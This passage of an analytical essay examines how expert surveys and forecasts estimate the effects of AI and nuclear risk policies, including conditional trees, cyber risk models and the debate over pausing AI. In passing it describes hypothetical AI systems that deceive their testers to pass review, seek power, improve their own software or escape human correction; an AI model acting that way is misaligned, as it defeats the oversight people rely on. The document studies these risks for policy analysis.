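Some question formats make it harder for experts to approve of everything. Uuk and colleagues also asked each expert to pick the ten measures that would work best in combination. If the experts had picked at random, each measure would have appeared on about 37% of the lists. Almost two-thirds of the lists included outside audits, too many to be chance. The eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend each appeared on more than 40% of the lists, but that threshold is barely above the random level, so passing it alone is weak evidence that experts preferred a measure.

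The measures also ranked somewhat differently in the experts' lists of ten than in their individual ratings. Banning high-stakes uses of AI ranked higher in the lists, while giving vetted researchers access to models ranked lower. Researcher access may add little once a developer has outside auditors, which would be a sensible reason to leave it out. But Uuk and colleagues warn that the survey was complicated and that the differences may just reflect inconsistent answers.

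In best-worst scaling, respondents see a few measures at a time, perhaps four, and pick the most and the least effective, instead of judging all the measures at once. Those two picks settle five of the six comparisons between pairs of the four measures. With 27 sets of four, each of 27 measures can appear four times. A measure's score is the number of times respondents picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst. Everyone makes the same number of "best" and "worst" picks, so generous respondents have no more influence on the scores than strict ones.

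Respondents could also divide 100 points, or an imaginary budget, among the measures. Someone who would mark "strongly agree" for both audits and incident reporting could then show a difference between them by giving 60 points to audits and 5 to incident reporting. But she could still give every measure the same amount, and how she divides a budget would depend on each measure's cost and chance of success as well as its effect on risk.

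| Format | Must respondents make distinctions? | Does it give the size of the effect? | Could it show that nothing works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rating | No | No | Yes |
| Top ten | Only between chosen and unchosen measures | No | No |
| Best-worst scaling | Yes | No, only relative strength | No |
| Dividing a budget | No | No, only relative priority | No |
| Separate conditional probabilities | No | Yes | Yes |

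A format that forces respondents to distinguish between measures always puts one measure first, even if a respondent thinks they are all useless or can't tell them apart. If she gives a separate probability for each measure, she can say so. If she still gives different numbers, they are better evidence that she sees a difference, especially if other respondents put the measures in the same order.

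### Six policies against nuclear war

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) used this last format to study nuclear war in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* They asked 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy and 41 superforecasters about the risk that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median expert put the risk at 5% and the median superforecaster at 1%.

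In a second survey, from June to August 2024, nearly all of them estimated how the risk would change under each of six policies and under all six together. They were supposed to count only each policy's causal effect, not what its adoption might reveal about relations between countries.

| Policy | Median expert's relative reduction | Middle half of experts | Median superforecaster's relative reduction | Experts who expected no effect |
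|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 10–51% | 15% | 11% |
| Reviews by each state of how its weapons might be launched by mistake | 20% | 6–39% | 10% | 22% |
| Joint risk assessment of AI in nuclear command systems, and a halt to high-risk uses | 20% | 4–40% | 7% | 22% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban by all nuclear-armed states | 10% | 0–33% | 5% | 39% |
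| An end to the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 0–25% | 3% | 28% |
| A treaty against producing more material for weapons | 9% | 0–22% | 3% | 42% |
| All six together | 50% | 31–80% | 42% | 4% |

The median expert expected the crisis network to remove almost three times as much of the risk as the treaty on weapons material. The superforecasters expected less from every policy, but their medians put the policies in essentially the same order, with no pair reversed. Many respondents also said that a well-known proposal would do nothing. 8% of experts thought that ending the president's sole authority would increase the risk, mainly because it could slow the American response in a crisis and weaken deterrence.

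These, too, came from a list of policies that Williams and colleagues had selected partly for their potential to affect the risk. So respondents can still tell measures apart when all of them were chosen in advance as promising.

Individual experts still disagreed widely. The middle half of their answers for the crisis network runs from 10% to 51%, a range of 41 points, while the highest and lowest policy medians are 16 points apart. Differences between respondents may therefore explain a large share of the variation here as well, though medians and quartiles are not enough to calculate that share. Experts with more years in the field tended to expect less from the policies in general, so at least some of the variation probably comes from how optimistic experts are about policy overall.

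Respondents also ranked nine policies, the six in the table and three specific to one region. When asked where $500 million of campaign funding should go, 70% of experts put the crisis network in their top three and 17% put the treaty on weapons material there. If they had ranked the policies at random, each would have been in the top three a third of the time.

A ranking may not show how large an effect is, however, and it depends on what people are ranking. The median expert expected the AI policy to reduce risk by twice as much as the test ban. Yet on average, experts ranked the test ban slightly higher when asked which policies they would like to see in force (4.3 against 4.6, where 1 is best). When they ranked policies for funding, they put the AI policy well ahead, at 3.6 against 4.7. They thought funding would raise the AI policy's chance of adoption from 20% to 30%, but the test ban's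 only from 6.5% to 10%.

The estimate for all six policies together is a useful check on the separate ones. The experts' six median reductions add up to 94%, but the median expert expected the whole package to remove only 50% of the risk. Some of the gap comes from adding the medians, since they would imply a reduction of only about 65% if the policies worked independently. The experts apparently also thought that some of the policies would prevent the same wars. Anyone who collects separate estimates for licensing, audits and compute reporting should therefore also ask for an estimate of their combined effect, instead of adding up the separate ones.

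The median expert spent about seven and a half hours on the two nuclear surveys, and the median superforecaster about 13. The median respondent to the 2023 AI survey spent 11 minutes. The sharper distinctions in the nuclear surveys may therefore be due as much to time spent as to format. Nuclear experts also have decades of experience with treaties and hotlines, while most of the AI measures are only a few years old. A fairer test for AI would ask one panel how much it agrees with each measure on a list, and then how much each would change the probability of a catastrophe.

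## Through which channels is a policy expected to act?

The nuclear experts estimated a policy's effect on the risk of war in one step, and readers can't tell from a figure such as 25% how a respondent arrived at it. With decomposition, respondents first estimate how much a policy changes the chance of an intermediate event, and then how much that event changes the risk of catastrophe.

Suppose a law lowers the chance that criminals steal a dangerous AI model from 30% to 10%, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% after a theft and 5% otherwise. The risk without the law is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%. With the law, it is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5%.

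Two people who disagree about the 3-point reduction can find out whether they disagree about thefts or about what follows a theft. A security specialist can estimate the effect on thefts without having a view on catastrophe. But the calculation counts only the benefit of preventing thefts. If the law also made companies more careful in general, the 20% and the 5% would change too.

A channel is a way that a policy changes risk. Most of the argument about AI governance concerns five channels, each of which can raise or lower risk. The table uses a licensing law as an example.

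| Channel | How licensing could lower the risk | How it could raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Reviews delay the most capable models, so researchers have longer to make them safe | AI tools for defence also arrive later |
| Racing | Nobody gains by skipping tests that every developer must pass | Leading companies lose their head start, and those behind them hurry to overtake |
| Misuse | Companies must screen customers and block dangerous requests | Users switch to unlicensed models with fewer protections |
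| Safety investment | Companies spend more on safety because they can't sell a model without showing that it is safe | Companies spend the money on paperwork that satisfies the regulator |
| Movement to less regulated places | Other countries copy the law | Developers move to countries without one |

### A worked example

Suppose an expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, with 3 percentage points from misuse and 7 from loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer correct or shut down. She expects a licensing law to multiply the misuse risk by 0.8. She multiplies the loss-of-control risk by 0.9 for the extra time, 0.9 for the extra investment in safety, and 1.1 for more intense racing.

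- Misuse: 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 points
- Loss of control: 7 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 1.1 ≈ 6.2 points
- Total risk with the law: about 8.6%

The law removes about 1.4 percentage points, or 14% of the risk. But this result depends heavily on its assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row changes only one of them.

| Change to the example | Risk with the law |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6% |
| The racing factor is 1.4 instead of 1.1 | 10.3% |
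| Time and investment are the same benefit, so only one factor of 0.9 applies | 9.3% |
| Time and investment reinforce each other, with a joint factor of 0.7 | 7.8% |
| A quarter of AI development moves abroad, where the risk stays as it was | 9.0% |
| A quarter moves abroad, where the risk is half as high again | 10.2% |

The law does more harm than good once the racing factor exceeds about 1.34. Two experts could agree on everything else and still disagree about whether to pass it. (The last two rows assume that each place contributes to the risk in proportion to its share of development.)

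The third row deals with double counting. Extra time lowers the risk mainly because people use it for safety work. If the expert included that work in both her factor for time and her factor for investment, she counted it twice, and the law's benefit is half as large as her estimate implies. Racing can lead her to understate the benefit instead, since a race is dangerous partly because it leaves less time.

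In the fourth row, the two channels interact. Research needs both time and money, so a year's delay and extra funding may together lower the risk more than their separate factors suggest. Survey designers can deal with both problems by asking about each channel given the ones before it: "If the law has already delayed these models by a year, how much would the extra investment lower the risk?"

### The AI Pathways workshop

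The 2023 workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute was an early attempt to quantify intermediate steps. About 20 subject experts and professional forecasters took part. The organisers described four possible worlds in 2030, and the experts named developments that would make one or another more likely. Small teams then forecast how likely certain policies were and how they would affect some of these developments.

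One such development was self-improvement by AI agents. Programs such as Auto-GPT, which had just appeared, call a language model repeatedly to pursue a goal. Participants estimated the probability that such an agent would improve its own "wrapper", the software around the model. They put it at 90% without restrictions on API access (the interface through which other software sends requests to a model) and at 67% with them. Their estimate was 60% if the US also adopted export controls on models, which would make it illegal for anyone there to publish an open model above a certain level of capability.

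The 23-point drop with API restrictions and the further 7-point drop when export controls are added don't establish which measure matters more. According to Aldred, participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance of being in place by 2027 and both measures together a 5% chance. Most futures with API restrictions therefore also have export controls, and the 67% already reflects this. For all these figures to be consistent, the probability with API restrictions alone would have to be about 85%, and adding export controls would lower it by 25 points. Nobody at the workshop gave that 85%, though, and medians from five or six people needn't be consistent.

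The workshop also touched on racing. Participants put the chance of more than ten developers at the frontier in 2030 at 68% with limits on computing power and 51% without. (Aldred doesn't say which percentage is which, but says that participants expected limits to increase the number of developers.) They reasoned that the top companies could no longer pull ahead by using more computing power. More competitors could intensify the race, but the group agreed that the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh this. It didn't estimate either effect on risk.

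These percentages are also hard to reconcile with another forecast from the workshop. The median estimate was that only four developers would be at the forefront when AI transforms the world as much as the agricultural revolution did, and the middle half of answers ranged from two to seven. Perhaps different people answered the two questions, or respondents expected the field to narrow.

Participants forecast only a 15% chance that reporting of large training runs would become compulsory by 2026, and they expected such a requirement to have little effect on the number of frontier developers. They gave no figure for its effect on catastrophe risk.

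The same gap affects the other forecasts. Aldred says that participants were most optimistic about reducing risk through API restrictions and export controls, but the numbers behind this are forecasts of self-improvement, and producing a better wrapper is far from causing a catastrophe. The workshop's 2% forecast for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2030 was not conditional on any policy. Suppose API restrictions lowered the chance of self-improvement by that date from 90% to 67% and had no other effect. The risk of catastrophe could then fall by anything from zero, if self-improving agents were responsible for none of the 2%, to about half a point, if they were responsible for all of it.

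### Conditional trees

Filling that gap requires estimating the risk of catastrophe given each intermediate event. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this, developed at the Forecasting Research Institute. A conditional tree is a diagram that branches at each yes-or-no event and ends in a probability, here of human extinction from AI by 2100.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person which events, with at least a 10% chance of happening by a certain year, would most change their estimate of the extinction risk. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical of AI risk, and 11 experts, most of them very worried about it, then rated a selection of the questions.

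A question's score depends on how much a respondent expects the answer to change her mind. Let *r* be her present estimate of the risk, *r₁* her estimate if the event happens and *r₀* her estimate if it doesn't. If the event has probability *P*, the score is

*1 − [P·H(r₁) + (1 − P)·H(r₀)] / H(r)*

where *H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x)* measures how uncertain someone is who gives a probability of *x*. A score of 0% means that the answer would tell her nothing about extinction, while 100% means that it would settle the matter.

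For example, a respondent might put the risk at 10%. She would raise her estimate to 30% if an event with a 20% chance happened, and lower it to 5% if it didn't. A question about that event scores about 14%. A question about an event that would make extinction certain but has only a 0.1% chance of happening scores 0.7%, because she would almost always learn that it hadn't happened.

Several questions concern the channels above. Each multiple in the table is the average factor by which respondents' risk estimates would change if the event happened.

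| Event | Superforecasters: score | Superforecasters: change in risk | Experts: score | Experts: change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy AI spending by rival states, or by companies with none dominant, by 2030 | 0.26% | × 1.0 | 0.37% | × 1.1 |
| Huge AI investment, little political attention to safety, and experts who think alignment is hard, by 2070 | 0.54% | × 1.3 | 10.2% | × 4.2 |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the response achieves little | 6.3% | × 23 | Not asked | Not asked |
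| Legal limits on computing power in the US by 2050 | 0.13% | Not reported | Not asked | Not asked |

Signs of an arms race hardly changed anyone's estimate. In the licensing example, this result might favour a racing factor of 1.1 over 1.4, but only four experts rated the question, and they may have expected a race anyway. The question also asks about whether a race exists, whereas the licensing factor concerns how much a law would intensify one. The much larger multiple in the second row can't serve as a factor for safety investment either, because the event includes discovering that alignment is hard.

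The low score for limits on computing power is even easier to misread, because McCaslin and colleagues allowed any link between an event and the risk, causal or not. If governments tend to limit computing power when AI looks dangerous, the limits are a sign of higher risk even if they also reduce it, and the two effects may cancel out in the score. They almost did in the earlier invented case of a law that passes mainly after disasters, where a question about whether the law passes would score only about 0.003%. The method is designed to find events worth watching for, and a policy can be good without being one of them.

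Trees can also show whether events interact in their effect on risk. Seven of the superforecasters estimated the extinction risk in all 16 combinations of four events: the million deaths in the table, AI systems that shut many people out of banking or voting, cheap extinction-level pathogens, and an AI system that its developers have to shut down because it seeks power. When respondents considered these events one at a time, the events raised the estimated risk by average factors of 23, 13, 1.9 and 2.4. The product of these factors is about 1,400, which would raise the group's average baseline of 0.25% to an impossible 350%. When the superforecasters considered all four events together, the estimated risk rose by a factor of 10.7.

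Part of this gap comes from a few extreme answers. For example, one person would raise his estimate a hundredfold if AI shut people out of banking or voting. The average baseline had also risen to 0.94% by the second survey. But the events also overlap. If AI had already killed a million people, respondents would expect some of the other events too. Anyone who asks for a separate factor for each channel of a policy and multiplies them assumes there is no such overlap.

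The answers were not very stable either. Many forecasters at first gave logically impossible conditional probabilities, and the survey prompted them to revise. For the questions about 2030, scores from one-minute judgements barely correlated with scores from the same people's 20-minute judgements two months later, though the two agreed closely for later dates.

### Quantitative risk models

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power have used similar diagrams for decades. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a single failure, such as a loss of coolant, and follows what might happen next, with a probability at each branch. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that work on AI catastrophes has usually expressed uncertainty through narratives or multiple scenarios instead of explicit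 probabilities.

The most detailed attempt to change this is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. The chance of success depends on each stage of the attack, such as getting into the victim's network. For every factor, the paper compares attackers who make little or no use of AI with attackers who use an AI model that reaches a given score on tests of hacking ability.

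A policy could reduce the expected damage from attacks by making them less likely to succeed. If 200 groups each attempt five attacks a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $3 million in damage, the expected damage is $60 million a year. A law that halved the chance of success would reduce it to $30 million, unless the attackers responded by trying twice as often. However, the published models compare attacks with and without AI, not with and without a law. Their output is economic damage per year, so estimating the risk of catastrophe would require a further step.

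Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the nine models in two rounds, with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. The researchers also used language models to simulate experts, which let them cover all nine kinds of attack. The simulated experts' probabilities were similar to the human experts', but their estimates of the total risk were lower and their answers showed less uncertainty. This lower uncertainty is a reason for caution, because confident estimates that are cheap to produce could easily displace more hesitant ones from people.

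In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They publish the numbers so that experts can see exactly where they disagree. Locating disagreement is probably also the main benefit of decomposing policy questions.

Cyberattacks are also the easiest case to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the same kind of multiplication for biological attacks, but points out that cyber experts can draw on decades of recorded incidents, while biosecurity experts must reason about attacks that have never occurred. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the cyber study, is meant to extend to loss of control, although most of the testing so far has been on cyberattacks. Loss of control accounted for 7 of the 10 points in the licensing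 example, and there are even fewer past cases to use in estimating its factors.

### Does multiplying many steps make the answer too low?

Some critics object to any long chain of probabilities, arguing that people who estimate each step separately get too low an overall probability, a mistake often called the multiple-stage fallacy. Respondents may forget to assume that all the earlier steps have happened, which would usually make the next one more likely. They may also avoid probabilities close to 100%. If six steps each have a 95% chance, the overall probability is 74%, but a cautious respondent who gives each step 80% arrives at 26%.

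In the best-known chain in this field, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* compares his probabilities with the median estimates of a group of superforecasters in May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
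|---|---|---|
| People can build sufficiently powerful AI systems by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Aligning them is difficult | 40% | 58% |
| Misaligned systems do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power to them | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' median probability that all six premises hold was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. This looks like the fallacy, but taking medians could produce the same gap. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. The first gives them 100% and 10%, the second 10% and 100%, and the third 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But two of the three forecasters would give a 10% probability that both premises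 hold, so the median for both together would be 10%.

In answer to a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4%. That is higher than 1%, but it covers 130 more years.

Defenders of decomposition can reply that direct estimates are also biased. People often commit the conjunction fallacy, judging a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, which is impossible. The superforecasters in the conditional-trees study did this when their answers implied that extinction together with some other event was more likely than extinction overall. A gap between a direct estimate and a multiplied one therefore does not prove the multiplied one wrong. The survey about Carlsmith's premises sensibly asked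 respondents whether the two differed and in which direction, so that they could reconsider both.

If a respondent's chain makes the risk five times too low both with and without a law, the absolute reduction is also five times too low, but the relative reduction is still right. The list of channels is a greater source of error. An advocate who lists ten ways a law might help, and assumes that each cuts the remaining risk by only 5%, will conclude that the law removes 40% of the risk. An opponent can make the same law look harmful by listing ten ways it might backfire.

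## Would a pause lower the risk or raise it?

People who take the danger equally seriously disagree about whether a pause would make a catastrophe more or less likely, whereas disagreements about audits are mostly about how much good they would do.

The best-known debate on this question took place on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2023. Six months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking developers to stop training their largest models for half a year. West's *Debate series* (2023), which announced the debate, said the letter was unlikely to succeed but had drawn attention to slowing AI as a way to reduce existential risk. According to *Pause For Thought* (2023), an overview by the blogger Scott Alexander, all the participants thought AI was dangerous and many had signed the letter, but none argued for its six-month pause. Most people expected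 developers to need longer than that to prepare their next big model anyway, so the pause might not have stopped anything.

### Four proposals with one name

The participants disagreed partly because they had different policies in mind. At least four proposals go by the name of a pause.

| Proposal | Who stops or slows down | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral halt | One company | Less careful rivals don't overtake it |
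| National moratorium | Every developer in one country | Developers don't move abroad, and other countries don't catch up |
| Verified international halt | Developers in all the main AI countries | Governments can detect cheating and keep the agreement alive |
| Slowdown of a year or two | The leading developers, who give up some of their lead | They recognise when danger is close and know how far behind their rivals are |

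Alexander calls a short, well-timed delay a "surgical pause". Safety researchers learn more from advanced models, so the best time to stop is just before AI becomes dangerous. If China were two years behind when Western companies reached that point, the companies could stop for slightly less than two years and still be ahead. One leading company could do this alone, but it could pause for longer if others joined in. However, nobody may know when the moment has come or how large the lead is.

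Futerman's *Deconfusing Pauses* (2024) distinguishes a lasting moratorium, which aims to prevent the development of artificial general intelligence, from a slowdown, which aims to gain time. Existing kinds of regulation and economic policy could slow development without international consensus, but a moratorium would need unprecedented cooperation between countries.

The same proposal can be called both a pause and a slowdown. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. Semafor described it as a plan for a temporary pause, while Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wanted a "verified slowdown" by the US and China. The plan includes both. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two countries would raise an agreed ceiling on AI capabilities together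 in the early 2030s, then halt in the mid-2030s, when AI was about as capable as the most brilliant people. A survey question about "a pause like Plan A" would need to specify whether it referred to the gradual raising of the ceiling or the later halt.

### Time for research, institutions and verification

A pause could give researchers more time to learn how to control AI before it becomes dangerous. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose doubts that they would use it well. She argues that until GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, and their theories and toy experiments achieved very little. She expects a pause to bring back those conditions. A government might also require approval for safety experiments that could make models more capable, which would slow the research further.

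One commenter replied that the failure of the older work doesn't show that the newer work is succeeding, a point that depends on how hard alignment is. Another answer is that a pause could leave existing models in use and allow safety research on them, as David Manheim's *What's in a Pause?* (2023) proposes, provided that the research didn't involve building dangerous systems. Belrose's objection is therefore strongest against an early halt, because researchers would have far better models to study after a pause in 2026 than after one in 2023.

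Manheim was more interested in giving institutions time. He opposed an immediate temporary pause because governments had no way to monitor or enforce one. He wanted governments to start by registering large models, enforcing the laws that already applied to AI, and setting a timetable for an international moratorium. From 2025, every country's laws would ban training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed it. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, agreed that the world needed a multilateral pause on large training runs.

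Alexander expects such a regulator to be too cautious, if anything. He thinks regulators usually prevent harmful things but also prevent many good ones, which someone who fears extinction might accept. But this approach only works if the regulator can recognise a dangerous model. An AI that deliberately deceived its testers could pass, and a dangerous enough one might do harm during the tests. People who expect either outcome tend to favour a complete stop.

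Time could also make a later agreement easier to verify. Plan A would put the supply of new AI chips under joint American and Chinese control, trace existing chips through customer records and the electricity use of data centres, and move them to sites that each country could audit. Alexander reports that the group estimates inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. China or the US could still hide the other 1.5%, but the group calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The people proposing the plan made these estimates, and the case for a long pause depends heavily on them.

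### Stored-up compute and lost leads

The most common technical objection to a pause is "compute overhang". Developers make AI more capable through better algorithms and more computing power. A ban on large training runs doesn't stop chips from improving, so when it ends, companies can suddenly train much larger models. Gradual progress lets researchers find faults in weaker systems first, so a jump in capability could raise the risk.

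The size of the jump depends on how long the pause lasts. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two years, it would grow by 19% during a six-month pause and 32-fold during a ten-year one. The 32-fold increase would matter far more, unless the pause ended gradually.

Manheim agreed that stopping briefly and then removing all limits would make a sudden jump more likely, but said nobody was proposing this. His moratorium would end for one type of system at a time, as experts became confident that each type was safe. Plan A's rising ceiling has the same purpose. Belrose answered that the exit might not be so orderly, because political pressure to lift the restrictions quickly would build as countries outside the agreement caught up.

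A pause can also give the lead to less careful developers. The companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a voluntary halt, so Manheim and Belrose both reject a halt by a single company. Belrose applies the same argument to countries. She expects the least safety-conscious researchers to work for laboratories abroad, illegal projects to rent hardware there, and governments outside the agreement to invest heavily while they have the chance.

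A reply under Manheim's essay pointed out that Iran, Russia and North Korea don't produce advanced chips and are far from the frontier, so export controls could hold them back. That leaves China. According to Alexander, Plan A argues that China would agree because it shares many American worries and is currently losing, so an enforced tie would suit it. But an American government that believed it was winning could refuse a tie because China is behind.

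Past bans and treaties don't show clearly whether an agreement would last. One participant in the thread under Belrose's essay offered to bet $1,000 that nobody could name a powerful and profitable technology that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years. Manheim suggested ozone-depleting chemicals and human cloning, though he conceded that neither was a perfect match. After the debate, he said the comparison with nuclear weapons had persuaded him that a full moratorium was harder to achieve than he had argued. Arms control has had partial success. Alexander notes that the START treaties between the US and Russia restrained their arsenals for decades before lapsing in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

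### The dangers of a pause that works

Belrose would oppose a global pause even if governments could enforce it. She put the existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2%. She gave a 30–40% chance of tyranny if an enforced pause worked, because she thought it would very probably need a global government. She counts permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so on her figures the pause would remove at most 2 percentage points of risk and add around 30 or more.

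One critic replied that "working" could mean anything from an ordinary treaty with inspections to a new global body with its own military. Belrose said she had allowed for the ordinary treaty but considered it unlikely to be enough. Alexander thought the fear of dictatorship was misplaced, since global treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't comply.

Matthew Barnett, another participant, worried that a temporary pause might never end. The ban on nuclear tests above ground and several bans on genetic engineering began as temporary measures and became permanent. He argued that an indefinite AI pause would eventually either collapse, making all the computing power accumulated in the meantime available at once, or need ever harsher international pressure to keep it in place. Manheim was not convinced that countries would keep a policy after everyone had agreed it was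 irrelevant.

Delay would also leave the world exposed to other dangers for longer. Alexander estimated a chance of about 20% that AI destroys the world, but a chance of more than 50% that the next century would end in mass death or severe decline without AI, citing dangers such as engineered pandemics and economic stagnation. He still thought short, well-designed pauses could help a lot.

Alexander's figures suggest how much a pause would need to reduce the risk from AI to avoid raising the overall risk. Suppose that dangers other than AI carry a 50% risk of catastrophe, spread evenly over the century, and that advanced AI would end them. A ten-year delay would then add a risk of about 7%, so it would have to cut the risk from AI from 20% to about 14% to leave the overall risk unchanged. A one-year delay would need to cut it by only about half a percentage point. Alexander expects the other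 dangers to take generations to become acute, in which case a short delay would add even less risk.

### The nearest numerical evidence

No published panel study appears to include estimates of the risk of catastrophe both with and without a specified pause. The closest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which in May and June 2026 gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's probability that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

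| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute compared different speeds of AI progress rather than policies, so the 8-point difference by 2100 is not an estimate of what a pause would do. The written reasons give some support to the idea that slowing down would lower the risk. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. But a pause could also lead people to stockpile computing power, countries to break a treaty and careful companies to give up their lead. These problems wouldn't arise if progress were slow because AI turned out to be harder to improve than people expected.

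A pause might also fail to change the speed of progress. Suppose that only the two scenarios were possible, that they were equally likely, and that the median forecasts reflected the effect of speed alone. The risk by 2100 would be 6%. A policy that lowered the chance of rapid progress from 50% to 30% would reduce the risk to 4.4%, a fall of 1.6 percentage points instead of the full 8-point difference between the scenarios. Any harm the policy did would have to be subtracted from that benefit.

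Other LEAP answers give no sign that the experts shared one worry about a successful pause, that slower AI would leave humanity more exposed to other disasters that kill on this scale. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Combined with the median AI risks of 10% and 2%, those shares imply a risk of around 5% from everything else in both cases. This calculation is rough because medians don't combine exactly. The question didn't cover stagnation and social decline, which also worry Alexander.

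The experts also saw rapid AI progress as a threat to democracy. Assuming such progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, they expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. The tyranny Belrose describes could therefore come from rapid progress as well as from a pause, although LEAP's questions did not cover a world government that enforces a ban.

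*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research group, ran in 2023. The researchers disagreed on the broader question of whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity's future, even though more than half thought that six AI-related scenarios, such as authoritarian control of populations, deserved substantial or extreme concern. They broadly agreed that research to reduce AI's risks should get more priority.

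A researcher's preferred pace doesn't show how they estimate the risk, because they may believe that faster progress makes a catastrophe slightly more likely and still prefer it for the diseases that AI might cure. Doubts about very rapid progress may also help explain the split. In the same survey, AI Impacts asked 299 of the respondents about the argument that if AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Only 29% considered the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct. Plan A is meant to prevent this kind of acceleration, so people who doubt the argument would presumably expect less from the plan.

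Individual researchers have come closer to comparing the risk with and without a slowdown. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens, and considers loss of control more likely than not if the current race continues. If the two outcomes are treated as the same, the risk falls by at least 35 percentage points. Greenblatt's estimates for strong international cooperation and for almost no effort were even further apart. Both researchers compared whole strategies, so neither gap measures the effect of a pause alone.

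### When does a pause help on balance?

Suppose that a pause holds with probability *h*. If it holds, it cuts the risk by a share *s*. If it fails, for example because rivals ignore it or it collapses early, it raises the risk by a share *b*. The pause lowers the expected risk when

*hs > (1 − h)b*

or, put another way, when *h* is greater than *b / (s + b)*. If *s* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.2, the pause must have more than a 40% chance of holding.

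With a baseline of 10%, those numbers give a risk of 7% if the pause holds and 12% if it fails. Someone who thinks the pause has a 60% chance of holding expects a risk of 9%, while someone who thinks it has a 20% chance expects 11%. The first person supports the pause and the second opposes it, even though they agree on the baseline risk and on how much a successful or failed pause would change it.

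| Cut in risk if it holds | Rise in risk if it fails | Chance of holding must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 40% |
| 30% | 5% | 14% |
| 60% | 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 20% | 67% |

A pause "holds" here only if enough developers comply for long enough. A single company can easily stop its own work, but if its rivals carry on, the pause has not held.

The relevant probability here is that the agreement lasts once it exists. This is also different from the probability of adoption, which Plan A puts at only 5–20% for its plan or something like it.

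A treaty's length affects both sides of the condition. A treaty with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 60% chance of surviving ten years and a 36% chance of surviving twenty. With *s* at 0.3 and *b* at 0.2, the ten-year treaty lowers the expected risk and the twenty-year one raises it, unless the second decade of research increases *s* to more than about 0.36. In practice *b* might grow as well, since more computing power would have built up by the time of a collapse. Plan A makes a similar argument. It warns against going too slowly, mainly because the deal would eventually fall apart, and aims to finish the work within a decade or two.

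Calls from inside the industry have also stressed coordination. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reports that he proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, and that Anthropic committed to only the first without waiting for others. Unlike letting evaluators in, slowing down alone puts a company's lead at risk.

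The formula doesn't describe every objection. Belrose thinks a pause would do harm if it failed and more harm if it succeeded, so her *s* is negative. In her view, better verification would make the policy worse because it would make the pause more likely to succeed.

### How to report a split over direction

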